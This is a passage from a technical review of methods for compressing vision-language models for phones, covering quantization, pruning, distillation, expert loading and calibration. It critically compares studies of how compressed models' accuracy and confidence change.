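
### From four bits to two

Guo and colleagues tested these methods, including their own, SPEED-Q, on three small VLMs. The table gives average scores across eight benchmarks, which cover general image questions, diagrams, science, reading text in images and resistance to visual illusions.

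| Method | InternVL3-1B | InternVL3-2B | Qwen2-VL-2B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original, 16 bits | 63.67 | 69.97 | 62.33 |
| Plain rounding, 4 bits | 59.11 | 66.99 | 61.13 |
| GPTQ, 4 bits | 59.37 | 68.24 | 60.93 |
| AWQ, 4 bits | 59.54 | 68.25 | 60.44 |
| MBQ, 4 bits | 59.88 | 67.97 | 60.98 |
| SPEED-Q, 4 bits | 62.44 | 69.02 | 62.28 |
| Plain rounding, 2 bits | 4.61 | 1.99 | 14.63 |
| GPTQ, 2 bits | 7.02 | 8.83 | 15.06 |
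| MBQ, 2 bits | 3.81 | 7.04 | 18.52 |
| SPEED-Q, 2 bits | 51.48 | 59.47 | 51.94 |

At 4 bits, the choice among the four calibration-only or data-free methods makes little difference. Plain rounding loses between 1.2 and 4.6 points. GPTQ, AWQ and MBQ recover at most 1.3 of those points, and on Qwen2-VL-2B all three do slightly worse than plain rounding. MBQ scores higher than AWQ on two of the models and lower on the third, each time by about half a point or less. These results show no consistent benefit from MBQ at 4 bits, although the reasoning behind it is good. Larger models also seem to tolerate rounding better. InternVL3-8B lost only 0.6 points with 4-bit MBQ.

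Every method except SPEED-Q makes these small models unusable at 2 bits. A 2-bit InternVL2.5-1B made with plain rounding read the word HOLLYWOOD in a picture as "HALLY- v-", and the GPTQ version read it as "HLO, WOL, which".

SPEED-Q avoids the collapse by continuing to train the model during quantization. In this method, called quantization-aware training, the software rounds the weights on each pass, measures the rounded model's errors, and adjusts the underlying weights so that they still work after rounding. SPEED-Q first quantizes the vision encoder, using images only. It then trains the projector so that the encoder's changed output suits the language model again. Finally, it freezes the encoder and trains the projector and the quantized language model together. Doing everything at once gave lower scores on all three benchmarks where Guo and colleagues tried it.

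The comparison isn't quite even, because SPEED-Q used about 680,000 training samples, while the other methods used only a small calibration set or no data. Some of the models compressed with SPEED-Q beat the original. Qwen2-VL-2B rose from 46.4 to 50.87 on MMStar, one of the eight benchmarks, after SPEED-Q reduced it to 4 bits. The gain probably came from the extra training, since rounding cannot add knowledge. A developer who uses such a method ships a partly retrained model, and its behavior can differ from the original's for reasons unrelated to precision.

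Even with SPEED-Q, going from 4 bits to 2 often saves too little memory to justify the lower score. On a Galaxy S25 Ultra, InternVL2.5-1B took 1,855 MB of memory at 16 bits, 527 MB at 4 bits and 388 MB at 2 bits. The last step saved 139 MB and lowered the model's score by ten points. Going from 16 bits to 4 is easier to justify. The 4-bit InternVL2.5-1B has a 485 MB file and an average score of 62.46, while FastVLM-600M, a smaller model left at 16 bits, has a 1,517 MB file and averages 54.52. For a given amount of memory, a larger model at 4 bits will usually be a better choice than a smaller one at 16 bits.

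### Bonsai 27B and one-bit weights

PrismML's *Announcing Bonsai 27B* (2026) takes the same idea much further, with a larger model. The company started from Qwen3.6 27B, which takes about 54 GB at 16 bits and 18 GB in a good 4-bit build. In the smallest version of Bonsai, every weight in the language model is either +1 or −1, multiplied by a scale shared across its group. PrismML gives the size as 1.125 bits per weight, which matches one 16-bit scale for every 128 weights (1 + 16 ÷ 128). At that size, 27 billion weights take 3.8 GB, and the whole model takes 3.9 GB, including a vision encoder stored at 4 bits.

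A second version also allows weights of zero. A choice among three values carries log₂ 3 = 1.585 bits of information, and the scale adds 0.125 bits, for a total of 1.71 bits per weight, or 5.9 GB in all.

| Category | Qwen3.6 27B, 16 bits | Bonsai, 1.71 bits | Bonsai, 1.125 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Math | 95.3 | 93.4 | 91.7 |
| Coding | 88.7 | 86.0 | 81.9 |
| Using tools | 80.0 | 74.0 | 66.0 |
| Following instructions | 78.4 | 71.8 | 65.8 |
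| Knowledge | 83.1 | 77.0 | 73.4 |
| Vision | 72.6 | 65.2 | 59.6 |
| All 15 benchmarks | 85.0 | 80.5 | 76.1 |

These scores are impressive for a model that has lost 93% of its size. PrismML says the smallest version retains 90% of the original's performance, but the points missed rose from 15.0 to 23.9, or by 59%. Even in math, which PrismML calls "nearly untouched", they rose from 4.7 to 8.3. PrismML also says tool use stays within a few points of full precision, but the smallest version lost 14. Vision kept the smallest share of its original score, 82%, so the overall average is too optimistic for anyone who needs the model for visual tasks.

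PrismML estimates that an app on a 12 GB iPhone can use about 6 GB, in line with the developer measurements above. After loading the model's weights, that leaves around 2 GB for the cache and buffers. The company's phone demonstration used an image the model had already processed, so it doesn't show how long someone would wait after taking a new photograph. A phone developer would also want to see Bonsai compared with a seven-billion-parameter model at 4.5 bits, which takes up the same space.

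### Pruning

Pruning deletes weights from a trained model. The simplest rule is to delete the smallest ones, but a small weight can matter a great deal if it multiplies a large input. Wanda, a pruning method from 2023, scores each weight by

score = |W_ij| × ‖X_j‖

W_ij is the weight that connects input j to output i. ‖X_j‖ is the norm of input j, the square root of the sum of its squared values over the calibration data. Suppose one weight is 0.5 and its input has a norm of 1, while another is 0.1 and its input has a norm of 10. Multiplying each weight by its input's norm gives scores of 0.5 and 1.0, so Wanda deletes the first weight even though it is larger. Wanda compares only weights that feed the same output. It sets the lowest-scoring ones, often half, to zero and does not retrain the model.

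Setting weights to zero saves no memory by itself, since a zero stored in 16 bits takes as much room as any other number. The file format must also leave out the zeros and record the positions of the weights that remain. One common pattern keeps two weights out of every four and uses 2 bits to record the position of each. At 16 bits per weight, this shrinks four weights from 64 bits to 36. At 4 bits per weight, it shrinks them from 16 bits to 12, so deleting half of the weights saves only a quarter of the memory. Pruning of this kind therefore adds little benefit for a model that is already quantized, and many phone chips cannot skip the zeros to run faster.

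Engineers can also remove whole layers, attention heads or channels. This leaves an ordinary, smaller model that any runtime can load and run faster. It usually damages the model more than removing individual weights does, because it discards useful weights along with useless ones, so developers normally retrain the model afterwards.

### Distillation and models designed small

Distillation trains a small model, the student, to imitate a larger one, the teacher. The student learns from the teacher's probabilities and not just from correct answers. For a photograph of a fox, the label is simply "fox", but the teacher might give 70% to "fox", 20% to "dog" and 1% to "cat". The student thereby learns that foxes look more like dogs than like cats. Training reduces the distance between the two sets of probabilities, for which a standard measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

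KL = sum over possible next tokens of P_teacher × log(P_teacher ÷ P_student)

This version penalizes the student mainly for assigning low probability to answers that are likely under the teacher. Swapping the two models in the formula penalizes the student for assigning high probability to answers that are unlikely under the teacher.

SPEED-Q uses both versions to repair quantization damage, with the 16-bit original as the teacher and its quantized copy as the student. It gives the swapped version more weight when the teacher tends to be confident. On a test of reading text in images, the 4-bit InternVL3-1B scored 75.5 after training on correct answers alone, 77.9 with the teacher alone and 79.7 with both, which equals the original's score.

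A student with fewer parameters than its teacher needs less memory for weights, and usually for the cache and buffers too. But distillation takes far more computation than rounding, and the student imitates the teacher reliably only on the kinds of input used in training. If the training inputs include no dangerous requests, the student may not learn to refuse them as the teacher does.

Developers can also design a model to be small from the start. *A Modern Multimodal Assistant on a 6 GB 2011 GPU* (2026) describes one such model, MiniCPM-V 4.6, whose language model has 0.8 billion parameters. An image of 448 by 448 pixels enters the vision encoder as 1,024 patches. After the sixth of the encoder's 27 layers, a small network merges each square of four neighboring patches into one, so the remaining 21 layers process only 256 patches. After the last layer, another merger reduces these to 64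 visual tokens for the language model.

The language model also saves memory. Only six of its 24 layers use ordinary attention, whose KV cache grows with the conversation. Each of the other 18 summarizes everything so far in a fixed-size block of numbers. Together, these blocks hold about 4.7 million numbers, which take up less than 10 MB at 16 bits each.

### Fewer visual tokens and a smaller cache

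MiniCPM-V 4.6 was trained to work with merged patches. Visual-token pruning also reduces the number of visual tokens, but it does so in an existing model while it runs, by discarding those that seem least useful. FastV, a well-known example, keeps all the tokens through the first few layers. It then ranks the visual tokens by how much attention they receive from other tokens and typically drops the lower half, so the remaining layers have less to process.

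Dropping visual tokens mostly saves time. In Qwen2-7B, StreamVLN's language model, dropping 288 of 576 visual tokens frees only about 17 MB of cache, and the weights stay the same size. Dropping tokens also loses detail, and an average score can hide the loss because most questions about a photograph concern something large. If the user first asks about the people in a picture and then about the sign behind them, the tokens for the sign may already be gone. The step that ranks the tokens is also a new target for attackers.

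The runtime can also shrink the cache by applying the rounding formula to the stored keys and values. At 4.5 bits per number, StreamVLN's full cache would fall from 0.36 GB to 0.10 GB, a small saving next to 7.94 GB of weights. At Qwen2-7B's maximum context, however, the cache would fall from 1.9 GB to 0.5 GB, which could be enough to make the model fit.

Rounding errors in the cache persist because the model reads the same rounded entries for every later token. Keys are especially hard to round accurately because a few of their channels often hold much larger values than the rest. Some methods therefore round each key channel separately, so that large values in one channel don't reduce precision in the others. Other methods use more bits for the tokens that receive the most attention.

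### Loading only the experts a token needs

Many recent models are mixtures of experts. Each layer has many parallel feed-forward blocks, called experts, and a small router that selects a few of them for each token. The layer's output is the weighted sum of the selected experts' outputs. MolmoE-1B, for example, has 64 experts in each layer and selects eight per token, so it uses only about 1.5 billion of its 7.2 billion parameters for each token.

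This makes the model faster but not smaller, because any expert may be needed for the next token and a runtime normally keeps all of them in memory. Experts tolerate rounding fairly well, so Lee and Lee store the important ones at 4 bits and the others at 2. To judge importance, they measure how much weight the router gives each expert's output, separately for image and text tokens, then scale the two figures by how sensitive each kind of token is. On MolmoE-1B, the mixture took 3.45 GB and scored 56.31 on MMBench, a general test of image understanding. The model took 4.45 GB and scored 58.65 with all experts at 4 bits, and took 2.95 GB and scored 51.48 with all at 2 bits.

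Giving extra bits to the experts that mostly handle text, rather than to the image-heavy experts, raised accuracy by up to 4.98%. The full method did less well on a second model, DeepSeek-VL2-Tiny. There, the mixed build scored 67.53 on MMBench, barely above the 67.43 of a slightly smaller build with 2-bit experts throughout.

A more radical approach leaves the experts in the phone's flash storage and reads each one only when a token needs it. The Chinese company ModelBest and the open-source community OpenBMB released MiniCPM-V 4.7, a VLM that works this way, on October 13, 2026. The larger of its two versions has 35 billion parameters and uses about three billion per token. According to *把350亿参数模型塞进手机，面壁只完成了第一步* (雁秋, 2026), the quantized weights take about 15 GB of storage, while peak memory use on an iPhone is about 3 GB. That memory holds the parts every token uses, the current layer's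 experts and the KV cache. The storage size averages about 3.4 bits per weight, so some weights must be stored at less than the nominal 4 bits.

Flash storage is much slower than memory. When the software waited for the router to choose experts before fetching them, an iPhone 17 Pro Max generated only three tokens per second. ModelBest therefore fetches experts before the router chooses them. 张 (2026), in *端侧AI的普惠时代已开启*, explains that neighboring layers receive very similar inputs, so the software can use one layer's input to predict which experts the next layer will need. It reads them from storage while the current layer is still computing. The original router then chooses which experts to run. In most of ModelBest's tests, more than 80% of them were already in memory. The phone then has to fetch the rest, so a wrong prediction slows generation but does not change the answer. Systems that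 run the predicted experts instead avoid that wait but risk producing a different output.

With this scheduling and other improvements, the same iPhone reached 13 tokens per second within a month, and an iPhone 18 Pro Max reached about 20. 辛 (2026), in *对话面壁智能姚远*, reports that the roughly fivefold speed-up relies on using different precision for different layers and storing each expert's weights in one continuous block, as well as on the prediction.

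Prediction alone cannot explain these speeds either. Three billion parameters at 3.4 bits each come to about 1.3 GB per token, and reading that from flash 20 times a second would require 26 GB per second, far more than a phone's storage can deliver. Most of the active weights must already be in memory, presumably because they belong to the permanently loaded parts or because a recent token used the same experts. Speed may therefore drop when the subject changes and the model has to load experts it hasn't used recently.

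ModelBest calls the method lossless, and 辛 reports that the output is the same with the scheduling on or off. But both runs use quantized weights, so the claim doesn't cover the difference between this build and the 16-bit original. A later version generates more than 30 tokens per second, with an accuracy loss that the company describes as almost negligible.

An Android app with this model would use 3 GB, just under the 3.25 GB limit that Google's store will soon set for apps on a 12 GB phone, leaving hardly any room for the rest of the app. The model also needs 15 GB of free storage. 雁秋 reports that moving weights out of flash adds about a tenth to the model's power use, and the total is comparable to that of a demanding mobile game.

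## Do compressed models make different mistakes?

Two models can each get 80 of 100 questions right but fail on different ones. If software can pick out the answers that are likely to be wrong, a phone app can ask for a better photograph, send the question to a server or decline to answer.

Studies of compressed models often mix up quantizing a model with switching to a smaller one. The smaller model is trained differently and usually has a different design, so there is no reason to expect it to make the same errors as the quantized model.

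### How to measure misplaced confidence

At every step, a language model assigns a probability to each possible next token. Software can combine the probabilities of the tokens in an answer into a confidence score between 0 and 1, for example by averaging them. If the model is well calibrated, about 80% of the answers with a score near 0.8 are correct.

Expected calibration error (ECE) measures how far a model departs from this ideal. The tester sorts the answers into bins by confidence, usually ten bins of equal width, and calculates

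ECE = sum over bins of (share of answers in the bin) × |accuracy in the bin − average confidence in the bin|

Suppose a model answers ten questions:

| Confidence | 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.93 | 0.91 | 0.69 | 0.67 | 0.65 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct? | yes | yes | yes | yes | no | yes | yes | no | yes | no |

The five answers above 0.9 have an average confidence of 0.95, but only 80% of them are correct. The other five average 0.65, and 60% of them are correct. The ECE is 0.5 × 0.15 + 0.5 × 0.05 = 0.10.

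Coverage at a fixed risk is closer to what an app developer needs to know. It is the largest share of questions the model can answer, starting with the most confident, while the error rate among those answers stays at or below a chosen limit. At 20% risk, this model's coverage is 70%, because it can answer seven of the ten questions with one error (14%), and an eighth answer would raise the error rate to 25%. At 5% risk, coverage is 40%, because the model can answer only the first four.

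A model can get the best possible score on one measure and the worst on the other. For example, a model that gets seven of ten questions right, with a confidence of 0.70 on every one, has a perfect ECE of zero, but its confidence doesn't help find the three wrong answers. An app that filters by confidence has to accept all ten answers or none. Accepting all ten gives a 30% error rate, so coverage at 20% risk is zero.

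### A small model against a larger quantized one

*Edge Reliability Gap in Vision-Language Models* (Erol, 2026) compared two models that a developer might consider for an edge device. Qwen2.5-VL-7B, quantized to 4 bits with NF4, took about 4.5 GiB of graphics memory. SmolVLM2-500M, which has half a billion parameters and stayed at 16 bits, took about 1 GiB. Both ran on the same desktop graphics card, where they answered 2,000 questions about photographs from VQAv2, a standard test, and captioned 2,000 photographs from COCO, a standard image collection.

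The larger model got 55.6% of the questions right and the smaller one 47.8%. On captions they scored 91.0% and 92.2%, but those figures mean little because Erol counted a caption as correct if it shared a single word of three or more letters with a caption written by a person. Under this rule, "a dog on a couch" would pass for a photograph of a man on a couch. Erol may not have applied the rule consistently, since one of the published failures, a caption about a woman sitting on a bench, shares the word "bench" with the human-written caption.

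Erol then had GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, sort 100 failures per model and task by type. The published percentages leave out position and counting errors and those that fit no category, which hides how small some of the numbers are. Working back from the percentages gives these counts:

| Type of error | SmolVLM2, questions | Qwen, questions | SmolVLM2, captions | Qwen, captions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
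| Missed a prominent object | 19 | 15 | 41 | 16 |
| Right object, wrong detail | 50 | 28 | 47 | 77 |
| Plausible guess that ignores the image | 3 | 11 | 0 | 0 |
| Wrong position or count | 19 | 24 | 8 | 3 |
| Other | 9 | 22 | 4 | 4 |

In captions, the smaller model missed prominent objects much more often, while the larger one mostly got details wrong. On questions, the larger model made more guesses that suited the kind of scene but not the actual image (11 against 3), though this difference is too small to support much of a conclusion. GPT-4o also received only text, so it could not check the photographs.

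The larger model's confidence was about 0.999 on all 2,000 questions, although 44.4% of its answers were wrong. Every answer fell in one bin, so the ECE is confidence minus accuracy, or 0.999 − 0.556 = 0.443. No app could use such a score to decide when to abstain. The small model's confidence varied more but wasn't much more useful. Its accuracy was between 42% and 46% in every bin from 0.5 to 0.8, and only the 144 answers above 0.9 were clearly more accurate, at 72.2%.

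Qwen may not be as bad as this result suggests. Kurz, Wieczorek and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Impact of Post-Training Quantization on Reliable VQA with Multimodal LLMs*, measured over 82% accuracy on VQAv2 for 4-bit builds of Qwen2-VL-7B, the previous version of the model. Erol's scoring searches the reply for the reference answer, so a sentence that implies "yes" without using the word counts as wrong.

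The model's constant confidence is also odd. Erol suggests that short answers may have caused it, but the model was just as confident about its captions, which can usually continue in several reasonable ways. Perhaps the software recorded the probabilities after sharpening them for text generation, which would push them all toward 1.

Erol also tested how the models handle the word "not". One prompt asked whether it was true that something visible was NOT shown in the image, so the right answer was "no". On COCO photographs, the small model wrongly answered "yes" in all 100 trials, and the larger model did so in 14%. Erol describes the prompt as a question about a visible object, but the COCO version used the model's own caption.

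This result matters to any developer who plans to ask a small model "Is it true that nothing is in the way?" But it doesn't prove that the model ignores "not", because a model that answers "yes" to any awkwardly worded question would fail in the same way. Erol included no version of the prompt to which "yes" was the right answer. In any case, Hugging Face's official model card for *SmolVLM2-500M-Video* warns against using the model for high-stakes decisions.

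The scoring of this test was also loose. A reply passed if the letters "no" appeared in its first 20 characters, so "Yes, it is not shown" would have passed. The small model did better than the larger one on some other prompts. It passed 99% of the time when asked to name something absent from a VQAv2 photograph, compared with 56% for the larger model. However, any reply that didn't repeat the model's earlier answer counted as a pass.

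For a blur test, Erol chose 100 images on which both models had answered correctly. After blurring, each model still got 97 right. The larger model's 16-bit build scored 97% both before and after blurring, so the test gives no evidence that quantization makes the model more sensitive to blur. Erol concluded that it does, because the 4-bit build fell from 100% to 97% while the 16-bit build didn't change. But the 4-bit build started at 100% only because Erol had selected images that it got right.

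Erol also gives the wrong sizes for the small model's components, listing a vision encoder with 400 million parameters and a language model with 135 million. The header of Hugging Face's model card lists the 360-million-parameter version of the language model and the base version of the encoder. Marafioti, Zohar and colleagues (2025), who developed the model family, give the encoder's size as 93 million parameters in *SmolVLM*. The mistake is easy to miss because both pairs add up to roughly half a billion parameters.

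Erol suggests that a 135-million-parameter language model overrides the visual evidence. Marafioti and colleagues had already found that a large encoder paired with a language model of that size performed poorly.

The larger problem is that one model is 15 times the size of the other, and they also differ in precision and design. Erol acknowledges that any of these differences could explain the results. However, quantization cannot explain the small model's wrong "yes" answers, because Erol ran that model at 16 bits.

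### Same accuracy, different errors

To isolate the effect of quantization, a tester has to compare a model with its own compressed build on the same inputs. *GHOST-Q* (Rehman and Shafique, 2026) makes this comparison for three models with about eight billion parameters each: Qwen3-VL, InternVL3 and Idefics3. It compares each 16-bit model with its 8-bit and 4-bit NF4 builds on 25,667 questions with a fixed set of possible answers. One group of questions, MMStar, tests general ability with images, and the other five test whether the model's answers match the picture.

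Five of the six quantized builds stayed within two percentage points of the original on MMStar, a test of general ability, and the 4-bit Idefics3 gained 0.4 points. But on POPE, a set of 9,000 yes/no questions about whether an object is in the image, the same build got 257 questions wrong that the original had got right, and 145 right that the original had got wrong. Accuracy fell by 112 questions, or 1.2 points, but 402 answers changed.

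Rehman and Shafique tested two quantized builds of each of three models on six groups of questions, giving 36 comparisons. For each, they checked whether changes in one direction outnumbered those in the other by more than chance would explain. After correction for the number of tests, ten comparisons remained significant, nine of them on the questions about matching the picture. Accuracy fell in five and rose in the other five.

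All three significant changes on POPE were losses, while all four on the existence questions in AMBER, which also test whether models invent objects, were gains. Quantization may have made the models more inclined to answer "no", which would help on questions about absent objects and hurt on questions about present ones. Rehman and Shafique don't report how often each build answered "yes", so this is a guess.

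A comparison can show no significant difference even when many individual answers change. If 100 answers get worse and 100 get better, this kind of test finds no effect, although 200 users would have received a different answer. For the same reason, we can't tell from the navigation robot's net loss of seven episodes at 4 bits how many episodes turned out differently.

Even an unchanged answer can rest on different scores. Saha, Dipta and colleagues (2026), in *BEFORE THE FLIP*, tested LLaVA-1.5-7B on POPE. Only 265 of the 9,000 answers changed at 4 bits, but the gap between the model's scores for "yes" and "no" often moved. To judge the size of the movement, they compared it with the effect of removing the image's content by replacing every visual token with the same average token. For a yes/no question, their measure reduces to

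(gap after quantization − original gap) ÷ (gap without the image − original gap)

Suppose the original model favors "yes" by 3.0, the quantized build favors "yes" by 2.6, and the original without the image favors "no" by 2.0. Quantization changes the score by −0.4 and removing the image changes it by −5.0, so the ratio is −0.4 ÷ −5.0 = 0.08. The answer is still "yes", but the score has moved 8% of the way to where it would be without the image. The ratio averaged 0.076 at 4 bits and 0.009 at 8 bits.

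The other results don't support reading the narrower gap as a sign that quantized models rely less on images. The answers that changed matched the image-free answer no more often than chance. When Saha and colleagues used a plain gray picture instead of the average token, the effect vanished or reversed. A narrower gap could still make an answer easier to overturn, for instance with a slightly blurred photograph, but they did not test this.

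Keeping some groups of weights at 8 bits reduced the shift, but choosing the groups separately for each question worked no better than choosing them based on shuffled data.

Questions with fixed answers also do not test how a build behaves when it writes at length. Rehman and Shafique had all nine builds describe images in up to 256 tokens, and 88% of the descriptions hit the limit. Qwen3-VL hit it 79.1% of the time at 16 bits and 73.1% at 4 bits. A simple count of invented objects in these cut-off descriptions would be misleading, because it would depend partly on how much each build wrote before the limit.

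*VisionPsy-Nano* reports that small models can get stuck repeating themselves in long replies, another fault that short-answer tests miss. The paper's main chart combines accuracy at full precision with response times for 4-bit weights, so it doesn't show how accurate the faster 4-bit build is.

The quantized builds in *GHOST-Q* were also slower than the originals. On an NVIDIA A100, a data-center chip, Qwen3-VL's memory footprint fell from 16.3 GiB at 16 bits to 5.8 GiB at 4 bits, but the median time per question rose from 77 to 130 milliseconds. The 8-bit build took 291 milliseconds. The other two models were 2% to 5% slower at 4 bits and 44% to 60% slower at 8 bits.

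This is probably partly because the software has to convert compressed weights before using them, as it did on the navigation robot's board. Choosing among fixed answers also involves little or no decoding, the phase in which smaller weights save the most time. The result could be the opposite on a phone generating a long answer with a well-matched runtime.

### Can a compressed model tell when to abstain?

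Kurz and colleagues quantized only the weights of Idefics3-8B and Qwen2-VL-7B, using either MBQ, which balances image and text errors, or HQQ, which needs no calibration data. They measured a model's confidence in an answer by multiplying the probabilities of all its tokens. The table gives their results on VQAv2. The last column shows the results with the Selector, a small network that decides when the model should abstain.

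| Build | Accuracy | ECE | Coverage at 1% risk | Coverage with Selector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Idefics3, 16 bits | 79.3% | 0.051 | 23.6% | 36.3% |
| Idefics3, 8 bits, MBQ | 79.3% | 0.051 | 23.9% | 36.4% |
| Idefics3, 4 bits, MBQ | 78.1% | 0.052 | 18.0% | 32.9% |
| Idefics3, 4 bits, HQQ | 77.2% | 0.061 | 16.3% | 30.3% |
| Idefics3, 3 bits, MBQ | 71.2% | 0.039 | 7.2% | 19.7% |
| Idefics3, 3 bits, HQQ | 64.0% | 0.079 | 0.1% | 7.0% |
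| Qwen2-VL, 16 bits | 83.0% | 0.035 | 42.6% | 46.4% |
| Qwen2-VL, 8 bits, MBQ | 83.0% | 0.035 | 42.6% | 45.9% |
| Qwen2-VL, 4 bits, MBQ | 82.5% | 0.037 | 41.1% | 45.4% |
| Qwen2-VL, 4 bits, HQQ | 82.2% | 0.040 | 39.5% | 43.7% |
| Qwen2-VL, 3 bits, MBQ | 81.2% | 0.046 | 37.7% | 40.8% |
| Qwen2-VL, 3 bits, HQQ | 80.1% | 0.091 | 21.2% | 37.1% |

Rounding to 8 bits changed almost nothing. Rounding to 4 bits with MBQ lowered Idefics3's accuracy by only 1.2 points, but its coverage at 1% risk fell from 23.6% to 18.0%. An app that tolerates one error per hundred answers could therefore answer 180 of 1,000 questions instead of 236. The same app using Qwen2-VL would lose only 15 answers per 1,000 questions.

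ECE is misleading at 3 bits. The 3-bit Idefics3 quantized with MBQ has a lower ECE than the original model but loses more than two thirds of its coverage. Its confidence is closer to its accuracy on average, but it is much worse at separating right answers from wrong ones. Kurz and colleagues write that calibration deteriorates as the bit width falls, which is not true of this model.

The Selector has two layers and predicts whether an answer is correct. Its inputs are summaries of the image and the question, the VLM's internal state when it generates the answer's first token, and the answer's overall probability. Kurz and colleagues trained it on VQAv2 questions with known answers, without changing the VLM's weights. The app sets a threshold and withholds any answer that scores below it.

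When both the original and the quantized build have a Selector, quantization lowers coverage by 3.4 points for Idefics3, from 36.3% to 32.9% with 4-bit MBQ, and by 1.0 point for Qwen2-VL. The quantized Idefics3 with a Selector has higher coverage than the original without one, but this isn't a fair comparison because the Selector also improves the original.

A Selector trained on one kind of question may also fail on another. Kurz and colleagues gradually replaced the VQAv2 questions with ones written to fool models, and then with questions that blind people had asked about their own photographs. Accuracy and coverage fell for all builds, and the Selector delayed the collapse but did not prevent it. Everyday phone photographs are often badly framed or out of focus, more like those taken by blind people than those in VQAv2.

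Testers calculate coverage at a fixed risk once they know which answers were right. Developers have to set an app's threshold in advance, without knowing whether it will still work on new images. Ferdous (2026), in *Bigger or Cheaper?*, tested this with three builds from the Qwen2-VL family, chosen to separate the effects of size and precision. Each build had to identify the dish in 100 food photographs, choosing from four options each time. Ferdous presented every photograph in a clean version and 18 degraded ones, with faults such as glare, motion blur and low light.

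Ferdous used AUROC to measure how well confidence separates right from wrong answers. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, so a value of 0.5 is no better than chance. In the ten-answer example above, the right answer has the higher confidence in 17 of the 21 right-wrong pairs, so the AUROC is 0.81.

| Measure | 2B, 16 bits | 2B, 4 bits | 7B, 4 bits |
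|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 90.4% | 88.8% | 93.5% |
| AUROC, token probabilities | 0.95 | 0.80 | 0.98 |
| AUROC, confidence stated in words | 0.56 | 0.61 | 0.69 |
| Replies that stated a confidence | 99% | 64% | 100% |

Quantizing the two-billion-parameter model lowered its accuracy by 1.6 points but made its token probabilities much less informative about whether its answers were correct. The confidence the model stated in words was a poor guide to correctness in all three builds. The 16-bit model's stated confidence had a lower expected calibration error (ECE) than its token probabilities (0.011 versus 0.053), but this was because the model nearly always stated a similar high number and was nearly always right.

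Ferdous then set a threshold at which each build would answer 90% of the clean photographs, and kept it for the degraded ones. Under severe glare, the 4-bit 2B build answered 65% of the photographs, and its wrong answers were 12% of all the photographs. The 7B build answered 44%, all correctly, but with only 44 answers, a true error rate of several percent could easily have gone unnoticed.

The experiment used 100 photographs per condition, so at around 90% accuracy each condition produced only about ten errors. Some of the drop in AUROC may also come from a change in answer format. The quantized 2B build often left out the requested "Answer:" and replied with just the name of the dish. The probability of such a reply depends partly on how likely the model was to omit "Answer:", which has nothing to do with whether the dish is right.

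### When rounding improves calibration

In *Less Precise Can Be More Reliable*, Bouguerra, Montoya and colleagues (2025) report that quantization sometimes makes a model better calibrated. They tested ten CLIP-style models, which have an image encoder and a text encoder but do not generate text. Such a model classifies a photograph by comparing it with a list of descriptions, such as "a photo of a dog" and "a photo of a cat", and choosing the closest match.

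Bouguerra and colleagues simulated 16 quantization methods. In 20,160 runs with 8-bit weights and activations, calibration improved in nearly 40%, and both accuracy and calibration improved in 8.5%.

The effect on calibration depended on the compression method and the training data. Rounding a finished model generally made calibration worse, and expected calibration error (ECE) rose by an average of 98% when the text encoder was rounded too. Quantization-aware training lowered ECE by about 5%. Calibration often improved in models trained on carefully selected images, but ECE rose by 49% in models trained on LAION, a large and noisy collection from the web.

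A CLIP-type model uses a single multiplier to turn its similarity scores into probabilities, and quantization can make the old multiplier wrong. After Bouguerra and colleagues readjusted it on a small set of captioned images, the quantized models had an average expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.011, compared with 0.069 for the original models. But the original models kept the multiplier from their training, so much of the improvement may come from the readjustment, which could have helped them too.

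The proposed explanation for the benefits is that rounding adds about the same amount of noise to strong and weak signals inside the network. The weak signals, which carry fine detail, get lost in this noise, while the strong ones, which carry overall shape, survive.

This fits their other results. Quantized models became 8.9% more robust to artificial noise, blur and weather effects, but did worse on sketches and unusual photographs. They also relied more on misleading cues such as the background. On a test with animals in expected and unexpected settings, plain rounding widened the relative accuracy gap between the settings by 2.6 points at 8 bits and by 12.5 points with 4-bit weights. A quantized camera model might therefore cope better with a grainy night image but worse with an animal in an unexpected setting.

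ECE can also improve simply because an overconfident model becomes less confident. For example, a model that is right 70% of the time with a confidence of 0.80 has an ECE of 0.10. If rounding lowers its accuracy to 69% and its confidence to 0.74, its ECE falls to 0.05, even though it makes more mistakes. In an underconfident model, the same loss of confidence would raise the ECE.

### Why the studies disagree

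The disagreement comes partly from differences in model type. A CLIP-type model makes one comparison, and adjusting a single number can correct much of the damage to its confidence. In a generative model, a small change in an early token can alter everything after it. Results for text-only models are closer to those of Kurz and colleagues. *Quantisation Reshapes the Metacognitive Geometry of Language Models* (2026) cites earlier work in which 4-bit rounding raised calibration error, mostly on questions where the original model was already unsure. It also cites work showing that developers can recalibrate such models afterward.

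The number of bits explains some of the rest, but only among studies that round the same things. Kurz and colleagues found almost no effect at 8 bits because they rounded only the weights, while Bouguerra and colleagues also rounded the activations, which is harsher. In *GHOST-Q*, seven of the ten significant changes occurred at 4 bits and three at 8 bits. Kurz and colleagues found clear damage at 3 bits, though it was far worse for Idefics3 than for Qwen2-VL.

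Small models may also lose more from compression than large ones. The token probabilities of the two-billion-parameter model became much less useful at 4 bits, while Qwen2-VL-7B lost only 1.5 points of coverage with MBQ. The two experiments used different questions, quantization methods and measures, so this comparison is only suggestive.

The choice of measure can reverse the conclusion about a compressed model, as it does for the 3-bit Idefics3. Accuracy suits an app that answers every question, and coverage suits one that can abstain. A developer replacing one build with another also needs to count how many individual answers change. Refusals of harmful requests need separate tests because none of these measures covers them.

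### A larger model at 4 bits or a smaller one at 16?

Ferdous's results favor larger models at 4 bits for confidence as well as accuracy. The 4-bit weights of Qwen2-VL-7B take up about as much space as the 16-bit weights of Qwen2-VL-2B, but the 7B model was more accurate and its token probabilities were slightly more informative.

Tests of text-only models support this across a wider range of sizes. *Reliability Scaling Laws for Quantized Large Language Models* (Ayadi, Daróczi and colleagues, 2026) compared models with 1 to 70 billion parameters by total size in bits. At equal total size, 4-bit models were more accurate than 16-bit models with fewer parameters. At 3 and 2 bits, the models with more parameters were less accurate.

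They also measured how well a model's uncertainty separated right from wrong answers when the questions contained typos, slang or emojis. The largest models did worse on this measure than medium-sized ones, except at 2 bits. So a developer can't assume that the more accurate of two builds will also have uncertainty that better distinguishes its errors.

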